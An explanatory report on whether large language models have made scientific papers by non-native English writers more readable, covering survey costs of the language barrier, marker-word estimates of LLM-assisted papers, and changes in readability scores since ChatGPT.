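# Have language models made scientific papers by non-native English writers more readable, and do they make unsupported claims harder to see?

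## The language barrier in science and what "readable" means

Most research that reaches an international audience is published in English, and many of the people who write it learned English as a second language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a growing number of them have used large language models to help them write. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, translate and edit prose. An author can paste in a clumsy paragraph and get fluent English back within seconds, often for free. This may have made papers easier to read, but it may also have made unsupported claims harder to notice. Both effects are hard to establish, partly because researchers use the word "readable" to mean several different things.

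### How science came to use English

English has been the dominant language of science for only about half a century. Between 1880 and 1910, German, French and English had roughly equal shares of scientific publications, according to Scientific American's review of *Scientific Babel*, a history by Michael Gordin of Princeton. Gordin told The World (2014), a radio news programme, that the First World War ended this balance. Belgian, French and British scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and the international scientific bodies founded at that time worked in English and French. In the United States, 23 states made it a crime to speak German in public. The Supreme Court struck those laws down in 1923, but by then foreign-language teaching had shrunk drastically, and the generation of Americans who dominated science after 1945 mostly read only English. *Bioinformatics in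 Español*, a paper on teaching the subject in Spanish, dates the general adoption of English to the 1970s and lists its main benefits as a shared technical vocabulary and easier collaboration across borders.

Estimates of how much science is published in English vary with the database. The widely cited figure of 98 per cent fits the big commercial databases, which mostly index English-language journals. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, found that English made up more than 96 per cent of papers in one of these, Web of Science, but 75 per cent in OpenAlex, a free index with much broader coverage. When fourteen coders checked the language of a sample of OpenAlex articles by hand, the English share fell to about 68 per cent, because the index had labelled millions of Chinese, Russian and Korean papers as English.

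A good deal of science is published in other languages, but scientists rarely cite it. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (2025) reports that the English share of articles in Dimensions, another large database, fell from 93.9 per cent in 1990 to 85.5 per cent in 2023, yet 98.9 per cent of the references in those articles point to documents in English. For a researcher whose career depends on citations and well-known journals, the share of references matters more than the share of articles.

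### What the barrier costs

The most detailed measurements of the language barrier predate ChatGPT. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 researchers in ecology, conservation biology and related fields between June and October 2021. All had published at least one English-language paper as first author. The team chose eight nationalities to separate the effect of language from that of income. Bangladeshis and Nepalis represented low English proficiency and lower income, Japanese low proficiency and high income, Bolivians and Ukrainians moderate proficiency and lower income, and Spaniards moderate proficiency and high income. Nigerians and Britons came from countries where English is an official language. The questions were about real events, such as how many days the first draft of the respondent's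 latest paper had taken.

Non-native speakers took longer to read and write in English. Among researchers with only one English-language paper, those from moderate-proficiency countries needed a median of 46.6 per cent more time than native speakers to read a paper, and those from low-proficiency countries needed 90.8 per cent more. For the low-proficiency group, that is about 40 extra minutes per paper, or 19 working days a year for someone who reads 200 papers. Writing a first draft took the moderate group 50.6 per cent longer and the low group 29.8 per cent longer. One would expect the low group to need more extra time than the moderate group, which is a reason to treat these estimates as rough.

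In the same one-paper comparison, 38.1 per cent of the moderate group and 35.9 per cent of the low group reported having had a paper rejected because of the English, against 14.4 per cent of native speakers. Asked about revisions, 42.5 and 42.6 per cent said that journals often or always wanted the English improved, against 3.4 per cent of native speakers, which is the source of the much-repeated "12.5 times". Both sets of figures cover researchers, so they do not show how often manuscripts are rejected or sent back for their English. They also depend on the respondents' own view of why a journal turned them down, and an editor who complained about the English may have had other complaints too.

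Other weaknesses of the survey probably bias the results in the opposite direction. It reached people who were still in research and had already published in English, so it missed anyone whom the language had driven out. Amano and colleagues suspect that this is why the extra writing time disappears among senior researchers, because those who never became efficient in English may have left. The survey recruited through mailing lists, societies and universities, so its sample was not random, and its findings from environmental science may not apply to physics or medicine.

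A smaller study, *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020), found similar results among 49 Colombian biologists who had a doctorate or were working towards one. They estimated that a paper took 211 hours to write in English and 115 in Spanish, though individual estimates varied very widely. Fifty-nine per cent had paid for editing, and 94 per cent had asked someone to correct their English as a favour. For a 3,000-word article, publishers' editing and translation services charged between a quarter and a half of the average monthly doctoral salary of 947 US dollars. Researchers who need favours for every paper come to depend on contacts in English-speaking countries.

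In the Amano and colleagues survey, Japanese researchers tended to pay for editing, while researchers from moderate-proficiency countries tended to ask for it as a favour. Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers did neither for most of their papers. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 908 people and found that non-native speakers had published fewer English-language papers than native speakers of similar experience. The model's coefficients imply about a third fewer at an average career length. When papers in all languages were counted, the gap disappeared for the low-proficiency group, and the moderate-proficiency group had published more than native speakers. These are correlations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that non-native speakers simply do less research.

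Claudia Taubenheim, a microbiologist and editorial manager whose first language is German, describes the same problem from the journals' side. She says papers with robust data were rejected over their English, with comments such as "improve your English". Other researchers have tested experimentally whether referees also rate the science itself lower when the English is poor.

### What LLMs replaced, and what they joined

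*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes how spell checkers and grammar correctors could remove surface errors, and how neural machine translation later turned whole sentences into nearly fluent English. Grammarly, a writing assistant, and the translators Google Translate and DeepL were in use before ChatGPT. Even so, the 2021 survey found that researchers in all eight countries made relatively little use of machine translation. ChatGPT combined correction, translation and rewriting in one free tool, which mattered most to people who could not pay an editor or ask a colleague for help.

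Authors use language models for anything from minor corrections to writing the text itself. Some ask the model only to fix articles and verb endings. Others ask it to smooth a whole paragraph or translate one from Spanish into English. At the heavy end, the author supplies notes, perhaps only a list of results, and the model writes the prose. Notes seldom state how one result bears on another or how sure the author is, so the model, unlike a proofreader, usually has to fill in both. The term "LLM-assisted paper" covers all these uses, and most of the large studies cannot distinguish between them.

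Authors who declare using AI mostly report light use. Xu (2025), in *Patterns and Purposes*, examined 8,633 articles in Elsevier journals in 2024 and found 135 statements declaring AI use. ChatGPT or a related tool was the main one in 99 of them, Grammarly and DeepL also appeared, and about a fifth of authors combined two tools. The stated purpose was readability in 57.8 per cent and grammar in 19.3 per cent. Non-native English speakers made 83 per cent of the declarations. But under 2 per cent of the articles included a declaration, and authors who had a program write their discussion section have more reason to keep quiet than authors who had it correct their grammar.

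Researchers report more drafting in anonymous surveys. In one poll of 1,711 publishing academics, summarised in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), translation (13.5 per cent), proofreading (13 per cent) and drafting (12.5 per cent) were almost equally common. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, cites surveys from 2023 in which perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of researchers had used LLM tools to help write manuscripts, but this figure combines editing and drafting. The two are hard to separate in a questionnaire, since an author who asks for a "better version" of a rough paragraph could tick either box.

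Researchers disagree about how much AI help with writing is acceptable. Most of the professors interviewed for *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) had no objection to language polishing, particularly for non-native speakers. One contrasted "fixing commas" with drafting, which she equated with thinking, while another found an AI-written first draft acceptable in some circumstances. A third asked how an LLM differs from Google Translate when a student writes in their native language and pastes the translation into a dissertation. Taubenheim recommends drafting in one's own words and then using the tools as a "second reader", and also reports using one program to outline the same article and another to help formulate its thoughts.

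### Three meanings of "readable"

When the authors in Xu's sample declared that they had used ChatGPT to improve readability, they could have meant any of three things.

The cheapest to measure is a readability score, a number that a computer works out from the length of words and sentences. Two formulas recur in research on scientific papers:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

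Automated Readability Index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A higher Flesch score means easier text, with plain English at around 60 to 70 and university-level prose below 50. The Automated Readability Index (ARI) approximates the US school grade a reader needs, so a higher number means harder text. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) notes that the constants in the Flesch formula come from a regression that Rudolf Flesch ran in the original research.

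Changing a couple of words can move a Flesch score a lot. The made-up sentence "We use a commercial assay to determine protein concentrations in plasma samples and then compare the medians across patient groups" has 20 words and 36 syllables, or 1.8 syllables per word, so its score is 206.835 − 20.3 − 152.28 = 34.3. Replacing "use" with "utilize" adds two syllables, and replacing "then" with "subsequently" adds three. The sentence now has 41 syllables, or 2.05 per word, and its score drops to 13.1. The meaning is the same, and no biologist would find the second version much harder to read. For comparison, the median monthly score of ophthalmology abstracts moved only between about 31 and 28 in *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*.

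Splitting the sentence after "samples" and starting the next one with "We then compare" helps, but by less than the two long words hurt.

| Version of the sentence | Words per sentence | Flesch (higher is easier) | ARI (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 34.3 | 14.7 |
| With "utilize" and "subsequently" | 20 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| Original, split in two | 10 | 44.4 | 9.5 |
| Split in two, with "utilize" and "subsequently" | 10 | 23.3 | 12.3 |

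Comparing the first and last rows shows that an edit that shortens the sentences and lengthens the words makes the text harder according to Flesch and easier according to ARI. The formulas weight sentence length and word length differently, so a study's result can depend on which formula it uses. This matters for LLM editing because much of the change has been in word length. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), longer words account for most of the recent worsening of scores in abstracts.

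Researchers applied such formulas to science long before LLMs, since no other method can handle hundreds of thousands of texts so easily. *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (2017) covered 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 and found that they became harder to read. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) lists three drawbacks of a related pair of formulas: they were originally fitted to small samples, they reduce complexity to syllables and sentence length, and they ignore context and what readers already know. The formulas can also misjudge what is difficult for non-native readers. Spanish speakers have "utilizar" in their own language, so "utilize" may take them no effort to read, even though it lowers a text's Flesch score.

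Perceived clarity, the second meaning, is how easy people find a text to follow, which researchers measure by asking them. It reflects things the formulas miss, such as the order of ideas, ambiguous pronouns and missing steps in an argument. It also varies with the reader, so a cardiologist and a physicist will rate the same cardiology abstract differently. Ratings are expensive to collect, so samples are small. Perceived clarity also differs from comprehension, because a reader can find a smooth paragraph easy and still misunderstand what the experiment found.

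The third is closeness to native-speaker norms, which is often what a referee has in mind when asking for a native speaker to check the manuscript. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, measure it by how similar a paper's title and abstract are to those of US papers in the same field and year. They point out that a paper can become more readable without moving towards US English, and can move towards US English without becoming more readable. A text full of "utilize" and "subsequently" may sound native to a referee but have a poor Flesch score. Short sentences with a few missing articles can be clear and score well, and the author may still be asked to improve the English.

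### What none of them measures

A paper can score well on readability formulas, seem clear to readers and use idiomatic English, and still claim more than its data support. For example, if a trial found that a treatment lowered blood pressure in a third of patients, it would be true to write that it did so "in some patients" and false to write "in most patients". Both words have one syllable and four letters, so the Flesch and ARI scores would be the same. Both sentences are also idiomatic, and a reader would rate them equally clear.

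"Some" is a hedge here, a word that limits a claim, like "may" or "roughly". Claim drift occurs when editing removes a hedge, widens the scope of a statement or adds precision without new evidence. Counting hedges is a crude way to look for it. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* counts them as a sign of how confident a text is, but warns that such counts are probably incomplete. A count would also miss a change from "associated with" to "driven by", because neither phrase is a hedge. The only sure method is to compare the edited sentence with the data or the author's original.

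That job falls first to the author, who knows the data best. But a non-native author has to do it in English. According to Amano and colleagues, early-career researchers who are not native English speakers take roughly one and a half to two times as long to read a paper in English as their native-speaking peers.

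## How many papers are LLM-assisted, and whose

Few authors declare using an LLM, so researchers have to estimate how many did from traces in the text. The most useful trace is vocabulary, because LLMs use certain words unusually often. Some are showy ("delve", "underscore", "pivotal") and others are ordinary ("these", "potential"), and they all became much more common in papers after ChatGPT came out. One of these marker words can't show that a particular paper was LLM-assisted, because people used the same words long before 2022. But when hundreds of them become more common at once across a million papers, LLMs are by far the most likely cause.

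### From a word count to a share of papers

The method has improved a good deal since 2024. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied it to 1,194,287 English-language papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles run by the US National Institutes of Health. For each of 379 marker words from an earlier study by the same group, they calculated the share of papers that contain it. They then fitted a straight line to that share for 2018–2022 and extended it to 2025 to estimate how common the word would be if nobody used an LLM.

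In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, and the line predicted 33 per cent. If the prediction is right, LLMs had a part in at least the extra 17 per cent. The true share has to be higher, because about a third of the LLM-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and so add nothing to the excess. The relation is:

observed = (1 − share) × human + share × LLM

Here "share" is the proportion of abstracts that are LLM-assisted, "human" is the word's frequency in abstracts written without an LLM, and "LLM" is its frequency in the assisted ones. Rearranged:

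share = (observed − human) ÷ (LLM − human)

Nobody can observe the LLM frequency directly, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible share, because it makes the divisor as large as possible: (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.25. So at least 25 per cent of the abstracts were LLM-assisted.

This is still an underestimate, since LLMs do not put "these" into every abstract they edit. If the word appeared in, say, 58 per cent of assisted abstracts, the same gap would mean that 68 per cent of abstracts were assisted (0.17 ÷ 0.25). Counting abstracts that contain any of a set of words avoids this problem. An assisted abstract without "these" may contain "potential" or "delves", so if the set is large enough, nearly every assisted abstract will contain at least one of its words. The LLM frequency is then close to 1, and assuming that it equals 1 lowers the estimate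 only slightly. But if the set includes too many common words, nearly every human-written abstract will contain one as well, so LLM use can hardly raise the frequency further. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of different sizes and kept the one that gave the highest lower bound with an acceptable margin of error.

In tests on simulated papers with a known share of LLM use, the procedure recovered that share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, so the tests checked the arithmetic, not the straight line used to estimate those frequencies.

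### Results for biomedical papers

By this method, 89 per cent of the papers published in December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing or editing. LLM-assisted text is more likely to contain a marker word when it is longer, so the team also compared random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word passages |
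|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

In passages of equal length, LLM use was about twice as common in the Discussion (68 per cent) as in the Methods (32 per cent). In the Discussion and the abstract, authors explain what their results mean and how sure they are, so LLM use is highest where a lost hedge would do the most damage. Signs of an LLM appeared somewhere in 89 per cent of papers, but in only 40 per cent of passages taken at random from a paper (bottom row). The 40 per cent is probably too low, because an LLM can easily edit 255 words without using a marker, but it suggests that many authors use an LLM on only parts of a paper.

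### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the 379 words, concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The newer method gives 31 per cent for abstracts in the same year. Most of the difference arises because the 2025 study reported the plain gap between observed and expected frequency, which is equivalent to stopping at 17 per cent in the "these" example. The study presented its figure as a minimum, though it is easy to misread as an approximate total.

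Other early estimates came from generating text with an LLM, measuring its vocabulary, and calculating what mixture of human and LLM text would match the published papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1.12 million papers up to September 2024. The result depends on the model and the prompt. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two groups using this approach on computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 18 and 35 per cent.

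Many of the low figures also date from 2023 or early 2024, when fewer authors used LLMs, or cover only abstracts. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, scored the full texts of 7.3 million articles from four publishers by how often they used 228 such words, and found evidence of LLM influence in 12 per cent of articles in 2023 and 57 per cent in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's estimate is also too low, because the method assumes that human and LLM-assisted papers never use the words at the same rate.

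### How far to trust the baseline

All of these numbers depend on an estimate of how often people would use the marker words without LLMs, which nobody has been able to observe since 2022. The most damaging test so far is in Saad and Ting (2026), *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. They ran the Holzwarth estimator on full-length astronomy papers using ten words that LLMs would not be expected to overuse, including "galaxy", "redshift" and "observed". The result should have been close to zero but was 51 per cent, slightly more than the 47 per cent for the real marker words.

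Saad and Ting blame the length of the papers. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. The formula then magnifies small errors when a word is very common. If the line predicts that 98 per cent of papers will contain a word and 99 per cent do, the formula gives an LLM share of 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 50 per cent.

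Their alternative counts marker words relative to the length of the text and calibrates the result on 392 papers whose authors declared using an LLM. Across 207,111 papers, it gives 20 per cent for 2024, 54 per cent for 2025 (plus or minus eight points) and 87 per cent for the first half of 2026. This method also depends on a baseline, which for the 54 per cent figure is that marker words would have kept becoming more common as they did before 2020. If that rise is assumed to have stopped in 2020, the figure is about 80 per cent. None of the variants they tried gave less than 36 per cent.

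The criticism applies most to the 89 per cent estimate for full biomedical papers. It applies much less to the 255-word passages, whose length is fixed, or to abstracts, which are short. We can be reasonably confident that more than half of biomedical and astronomy papers in 2025 were LLM-assisted, but much less confident about whether the share was 55 or 80 per cent.

The baseline also becomes less accurate the further ahead it is extrapolated. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested this on 398,296 abstracts written in Korean by extrapolating to years before ChatGPT, when the true excess was zero. With a line fitted to two years of data, the largest false excess for any style word was around 1 percentage point one year ahead and 6.3 points four years ahead. The worst errors came from very common words. Among words that had risen to at least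 one and a half times their expected frequency, the false excess four years ahead was only 2.2 points, compared with a real excess of 16.1 points in 2026.

People also change how they write, which complicates estimates based on word counts. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", were becoming more common in spontaneous speech. An author who has picked up "underscore" from reading LLM prose looks like an LLM user in a word count. Other authors avoid words known as signs of LLM use. In astronomy, "delve" fell after mid-2024, while "underscore" kept rising. Saad and Ting estimate that an LLM-assisted paper used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know whether imitation or avoidance is stronger, but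 argue that both are smaller and slower than the effect of editing directly with LLMs. Their argument is plausible for 2025 but will become harder to defend each year.

### Which authors use LLMs most

Holzwarth and colleagues also sorted the papers by the country of the first author's institution, and used the same set of marker words for every country.

| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 |
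|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly native English | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All others | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |

Estimated use was about twice as high in mainly non-native countries as in mainly native ones. It was especially high in countries where marker words used to be rare. The team takes that rarity as a rough sign of weaker English, since many of the words are uncommon vocabulary such as "exacerbating". Japan is an exception, with one of the lowest earlier rates of marker words but an LLM share well below South Korea's or China's. One possible reason is that Japanese researchers were already more inclined to pay for editing, as the survey by Amano and colleagues found.

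The estimates for individual countries are uncertain, especially the low ones. The UK's figures imply that about 93 per cent of its papers would have contained a marker word anyway, so its estimate of 28 per cent is based on a gap of about two points between the expected and actual shares. The gap for China is about 14 points.

By 2025 the share of papers with a marker word was nearly the same in native and non-native English-speaking countries, at 96 and 95 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues see this as strong linguistic convergence. But the two groups could hardly have stayed far apart, since the native group began at 92 per cent and neither can go above 100. The measure also records only whether a paper contains a marker word, so a paper with one "underscore" counts the same as one with ten. Other measures are needed to show whether the papers now sound alike.

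Counting papers with any sign of an LLM may also exaggerate how much countries differ in the amount of text LLMs produce. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of sentences that look AI-generated in the Introduction and Discussion of 2.06 million PubMed Central papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. The share rose from 3.8 to 19.3 per cent in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 per cent in English-speaking ones. The starting values predate ChatGPT, so they must be mostly false positives. After controlling for journal, subfield and other factors, the extra rise in non-English-speaking countries averaged about two percentage points, far less than the difference between 72 and 37 per cent.

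The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different years and Liu and colleagues count a country as English-speaking if at least 20 per cent of its people speak English. But their estimator responds much less to light proofreading than to rewriting, so if many non-native authors use an LLM mainly to tidy their sentences, we would expect a large gap in the first study and a small one in theirs.

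The share of AI-generated sentences rose more in countries where adults scored lower on an English proficiency index (correlation −0.65). It rose 10.2 points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, which ranks first on the index. The rise was also larger when the corresponding author, who usually oversees the paper, had fewer publications and citations, was less than 15 years into their career or worked at a lower-ranked institution. First authors usually write the draft, and in non-English-speaking countries their seniority made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because people drafting in a second language face the same difficulty whatever their status, though they could not observe who wrote what.

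The country pattern also holds outside biomedicine. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5.2 million papers in all disciplines and found some of the fastest growth in LLM use in non-English-speaking countries. Gray points out that use is high in China and Russia even though ChatGPT is nominally blocked there.

All of these studies would group a Chinese postdoc in Boston with American authors, which probably makes the difference between native and non-native authors look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues also guessed nationality from names and got similar results, but a name is a poor guide to someone's first language.

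Researchers also use LLMs to write in their native language. Lee applied the Holzwarth estimator to the Korean-language abstracts and estimated that 42 per cent were LLM-assisted in 2025 and 72 per cent in 2026. The shift in the Korean abstracts began about a year after that in the English abstracts of the same articles, so Korean researchers seem to have adopted LLMs first for English and then for Korean.

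### Light editing or generated text

In surveys, researchers report editing with LLMs much more often than drafting with them. In a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28 per cent had used AI to edit a paper, 8 per cent to translate one and 8 per cent to write a first draft. In another, of 816 researchers, half had used LLMs to fix grammar or rephrase, and 21 per cent to draft paragraphs from ideas. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a Springer Nature survey of 1,017 researchers in which translation and summarising came first among the uses of AI, closely followed by manuscript writing and editing.

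Drafting with AI may be becoming more common. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 38 per cent of respondents to a later survey by the publisher Elsevier used AI to write or draft papers and reports. That question was broader than the one asked in 2024, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

Counting marker words can't verify these answers, because a paragraph that a language model corrected and a Discussion section that it wrote can both contain "underscore."

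Two findings suggest that "editing" with LLMs often goes beyond grammar. Almost all the declarations of LLM use that Saad and Ting read gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose, yet those papers used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate. Lee had several LLMs produce 1,437 Korean abstracts, some by editing real ones and others by rewriting or drafting them. Simple editing added too few marker words to explain their rise in published abstracts, even if every author had used it, but rewriting and drafting could explain it. If LLMs behave the same way in English, many authors who asked for language help received a rewritten text.

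## Readability scores before and after ChatGPT

Since ChatGPT came out, abstracts have become harder to read according to almost every formula researchers have applied to them. In most comparisons, the change is larger among authors who are probably not native English speakers. Scores should have changed if LLMs have rewritten as many papers as the marker words suggest, but authors who ask ChatGPT to "improve readability" presumably want text that is easier to read. Researchers disagree about whether the change is bad, because some treat a harder score as a sign of better English.

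### Preprints compared with a forecast

In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) analysed 1,250,890 abstracts posted to arXiv, a preprint server, between January 2018 and mid-November 2024. arXiv does not record anyone's first language, so they had GPT-4o guess it from the authors' names. They counted a paper as non-native if every name looked non-native (817,580 papers), as native if every name looked native (62,433) and as mixed otherwise (370,877).

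They then estimated what the scores would have been without ChatGPT. They averaged the scores by week, fitted a model of the trend and seasonal pattern to the weeks before 30 November 2022, and used it to forecast the later weeks. The effect is the difference between the real average and the forecast. Over the last five weeks of data, in October and November 2024, the Automated Readability Index (ARI) was above the forecast by 0.88 of a US school grade for non-native teams, 0.63 for mixed teams and 0.56 for native teams.

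The rise of 0.88 is only a quarter of the usual spread (the standard deviation) between abstracts, though it corresponds to most of a school year on the ARI's scale. Because the ARI multiplies characters per word by 4.71, lengthening words by an average of 0.19 characters, or about one letter in every five words, would produce the whole rise. The weekly estimates for native teams were imprecise, and only the total accumulated over two years was clearly above zero.

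Dalaman and colleagues also measured lexical diversity, the number of distinct words in an abstract divided by the total number of words. Before ChatGPT, native teams had the most varied vocabulary and non-native teams the least. By November 2024, non-native teams were slightly ahead. Their ratio was 0.017 above the forecast, or two or three more distinct words in an average abstract of 154 words. Native teams showed no clear change. Longer texts repeat more words and so score lower, but a version of the measure that is less sensitive to length gave the same ranking.

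The three groups' vocabulary became more similar, but their ARI scores moved apart, and non-native teams ended up with the hardest abstracts to read. On the Gunning Fog index, which gives more weight to complex words, non-native abstracts again changed most, but the three groups ended with similar scores. Whether the gap closed or widened therefore depends on the measure.

### Ophthalmology abstracts, 2000 to 2025

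Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken, in *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, studied journal articles instead of preprints, computing Flesch scores for 198,201 abstracts published in 67 journals between January 2000 and September 2025. They tried many possible turning points instead of assuming a change in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Two joined straight lines fitted the scores best when they met at October 2023. A delay of ten or eleven months is plausible because journals publish papers months after the authors write them.

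Until then, the scores had been rising by 0.008 points a month, so ophthalmology abstracts were slowly getting easier to read, unlike biomedical abstracts in general. Afterwards the scores fell by 0.222 points a month, a rate that undid more than twenty years of gains in about ten months.

To compare countries, Neubauer and colleagues used the 167,669 abstracts whose first author had an address in a single country. After October 2023, readability scores fell by 0.304 points a month for first authors in non-native English-speaking countries and by 0.095 for those in native English-speaking countries. Over two years, these rates amount to drops of 7.3 and 2.3 points. A drop of 7.3 points is equivalent to adding about one syllable in every twelve words, or changing "use" to "utilize" eleven times in a 250-word abstract.

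Abstracts from non-native countries had started out 3.2 points easier. This is compatible with the survey by Amano and colleagues, in which far more non-native than native speakers reported being asked to improve their English, because the Flesch formula doesn't measure grammar. At the fitted rates, the lead would have disappeared early in 2025 if it was still 3.2 points in October 2023, or late in 2025 if it had grown to about 5 points by then, as the earlier trends imply. Either way, the two groups reached about the same score because abstracts from non-native countries got harder more quickly.

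New authors with a different style could have produced a fall like this without anyone changing how they write. To check, Neubauer and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 6,418 authors who had published both before and after October 2023, allowing each author a different starting level. Their scores rose by 0.010 points a month before the turning point and fell by 0.170 points a month afterwards. The fall was about three-quarters of the overall rate, so turnover can't be the main explanation. The check pooled authors from all countries, so it does not show that individual non-native authors changed faster than individual native ones.

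Abstracts divided under headings such as "Methods" and "Results" scored 9.7 points easier to read than abstracts without headings. This difference was larger than the two-year decline in scores, even in the non-native group. Both formats became harder to read after October 2023.

### Longer words in simpler sentences

In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied seven indicators of vocabulary and fourteen of sentence structure to 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 the two sets of indicators moved sharply in opposite directions. Words became longer, and nouns and adjectives took up more of the text, while sentences and clauses became shorter and had fewer subordinate clauses. The pattern held in all 26 subfields and in journals of every citation rank. Words in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* abstracts had already been getting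 longer since 1950.

They then compared 2.47 million papers whose authors all had Chinese names and worked at Chinese institutions with 331,000 papers whose authors all had English names and worked in the United States or Britain. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. In 2024 average word length grew by about 0.1 characters more in the Chinese group than in the English-name group. This alone would raise the ARI by about 0.47, but shorter sentences would offset some of that. The result is close to the 0.32 difference between non-native and native teams in the arXiv study. The effect was similar for Japanese and Korean authors, small or inconsistent for German and French authors, and in between for Indian and Italian authors.

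The Chinese group showed no significant extra change in lexical diversity, which does not fit with the closing gap on arXiv. The two studies used different indices on different papers. Over half of the arXiv papers were in computer science, where the effect on diversity was about twice as large as in other fields. The evidence for convergence in vocabulary is therefore weaker than the evidence for longer words, which every study that measured word length found.

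Average word length can also rise because short words are dropped. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, gives the example of "adaptation of the user interface" becoming "user interface adaptation". Removing "of" and "the" raises the average from 2.2 syllables per word to 3.0. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, which covers 638,937 preprints up to April 2026, Hubarava and Ineichen counted articles and similar words inside prepositional phrases, such as the "the" in "of the interface". These fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words in AI abstracts and from 33.4 to 22.1 in medical preprints. Some of the increase in word length that readability formulas pick up therefore comes from the loss of short words. Phrases shortened this way save space but leave the reader to work out how the nouns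 are related.

Readability has continued to decline in the same set of preprints. The Flesch-Kincaid grade converts word and sentence length into a US school grade, with higher grades for harder text. After November 2022, its yearly rise increased by 0.54 grades in AI, 0.55 in quantitative biology, 0.36 in statistics and 0.17 in medicine.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, reported that the Flesch scores of arXiv abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics fell by 5.6 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Native and non-native authors, whom they classified by country, had similar scores throughout, and both groups' scores fell. Their data end in 2023, before most of the growth in LLM use, so a difference between the groups may not have had time to appear.

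Percentage changes in a Flesch score mean little, because its zero point is arbitrary and very hard texts can score below it. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* reports an average drop of just over 18 per cent across fields from 2020 to 2024, and more than 25 per cent in computer science and business. A one-point drop is less than 2 per cent of a score of 60, but more than 5 per cent of 18.68, the score of the human–computer interaction papers in 2026. Scores can also fall for reasons other than ChatGPT. Those papers first scored below 30, the "very difficult" band, at the 2022 conference, which took place before ChatGPT existed and a year after the organisers removed the page limit.

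### Were LLMs the cause?

The timing of the change suggests that LLMs contributed to it. Hubarava and Ineichen tried other dates as turning points and found that November 2022 gave the largest change of slope in 19 of 20 comparisons, although earlier dates often picked up some existing drift too. Dalaman and colleagues ran their forecast as if ChatGPT had appeared in November 2021 and found no significant weekly effects in the following year. But this tested the forecast over only one year, while their headline figure of 0.88 depends on a forecast nearly two years ahead.

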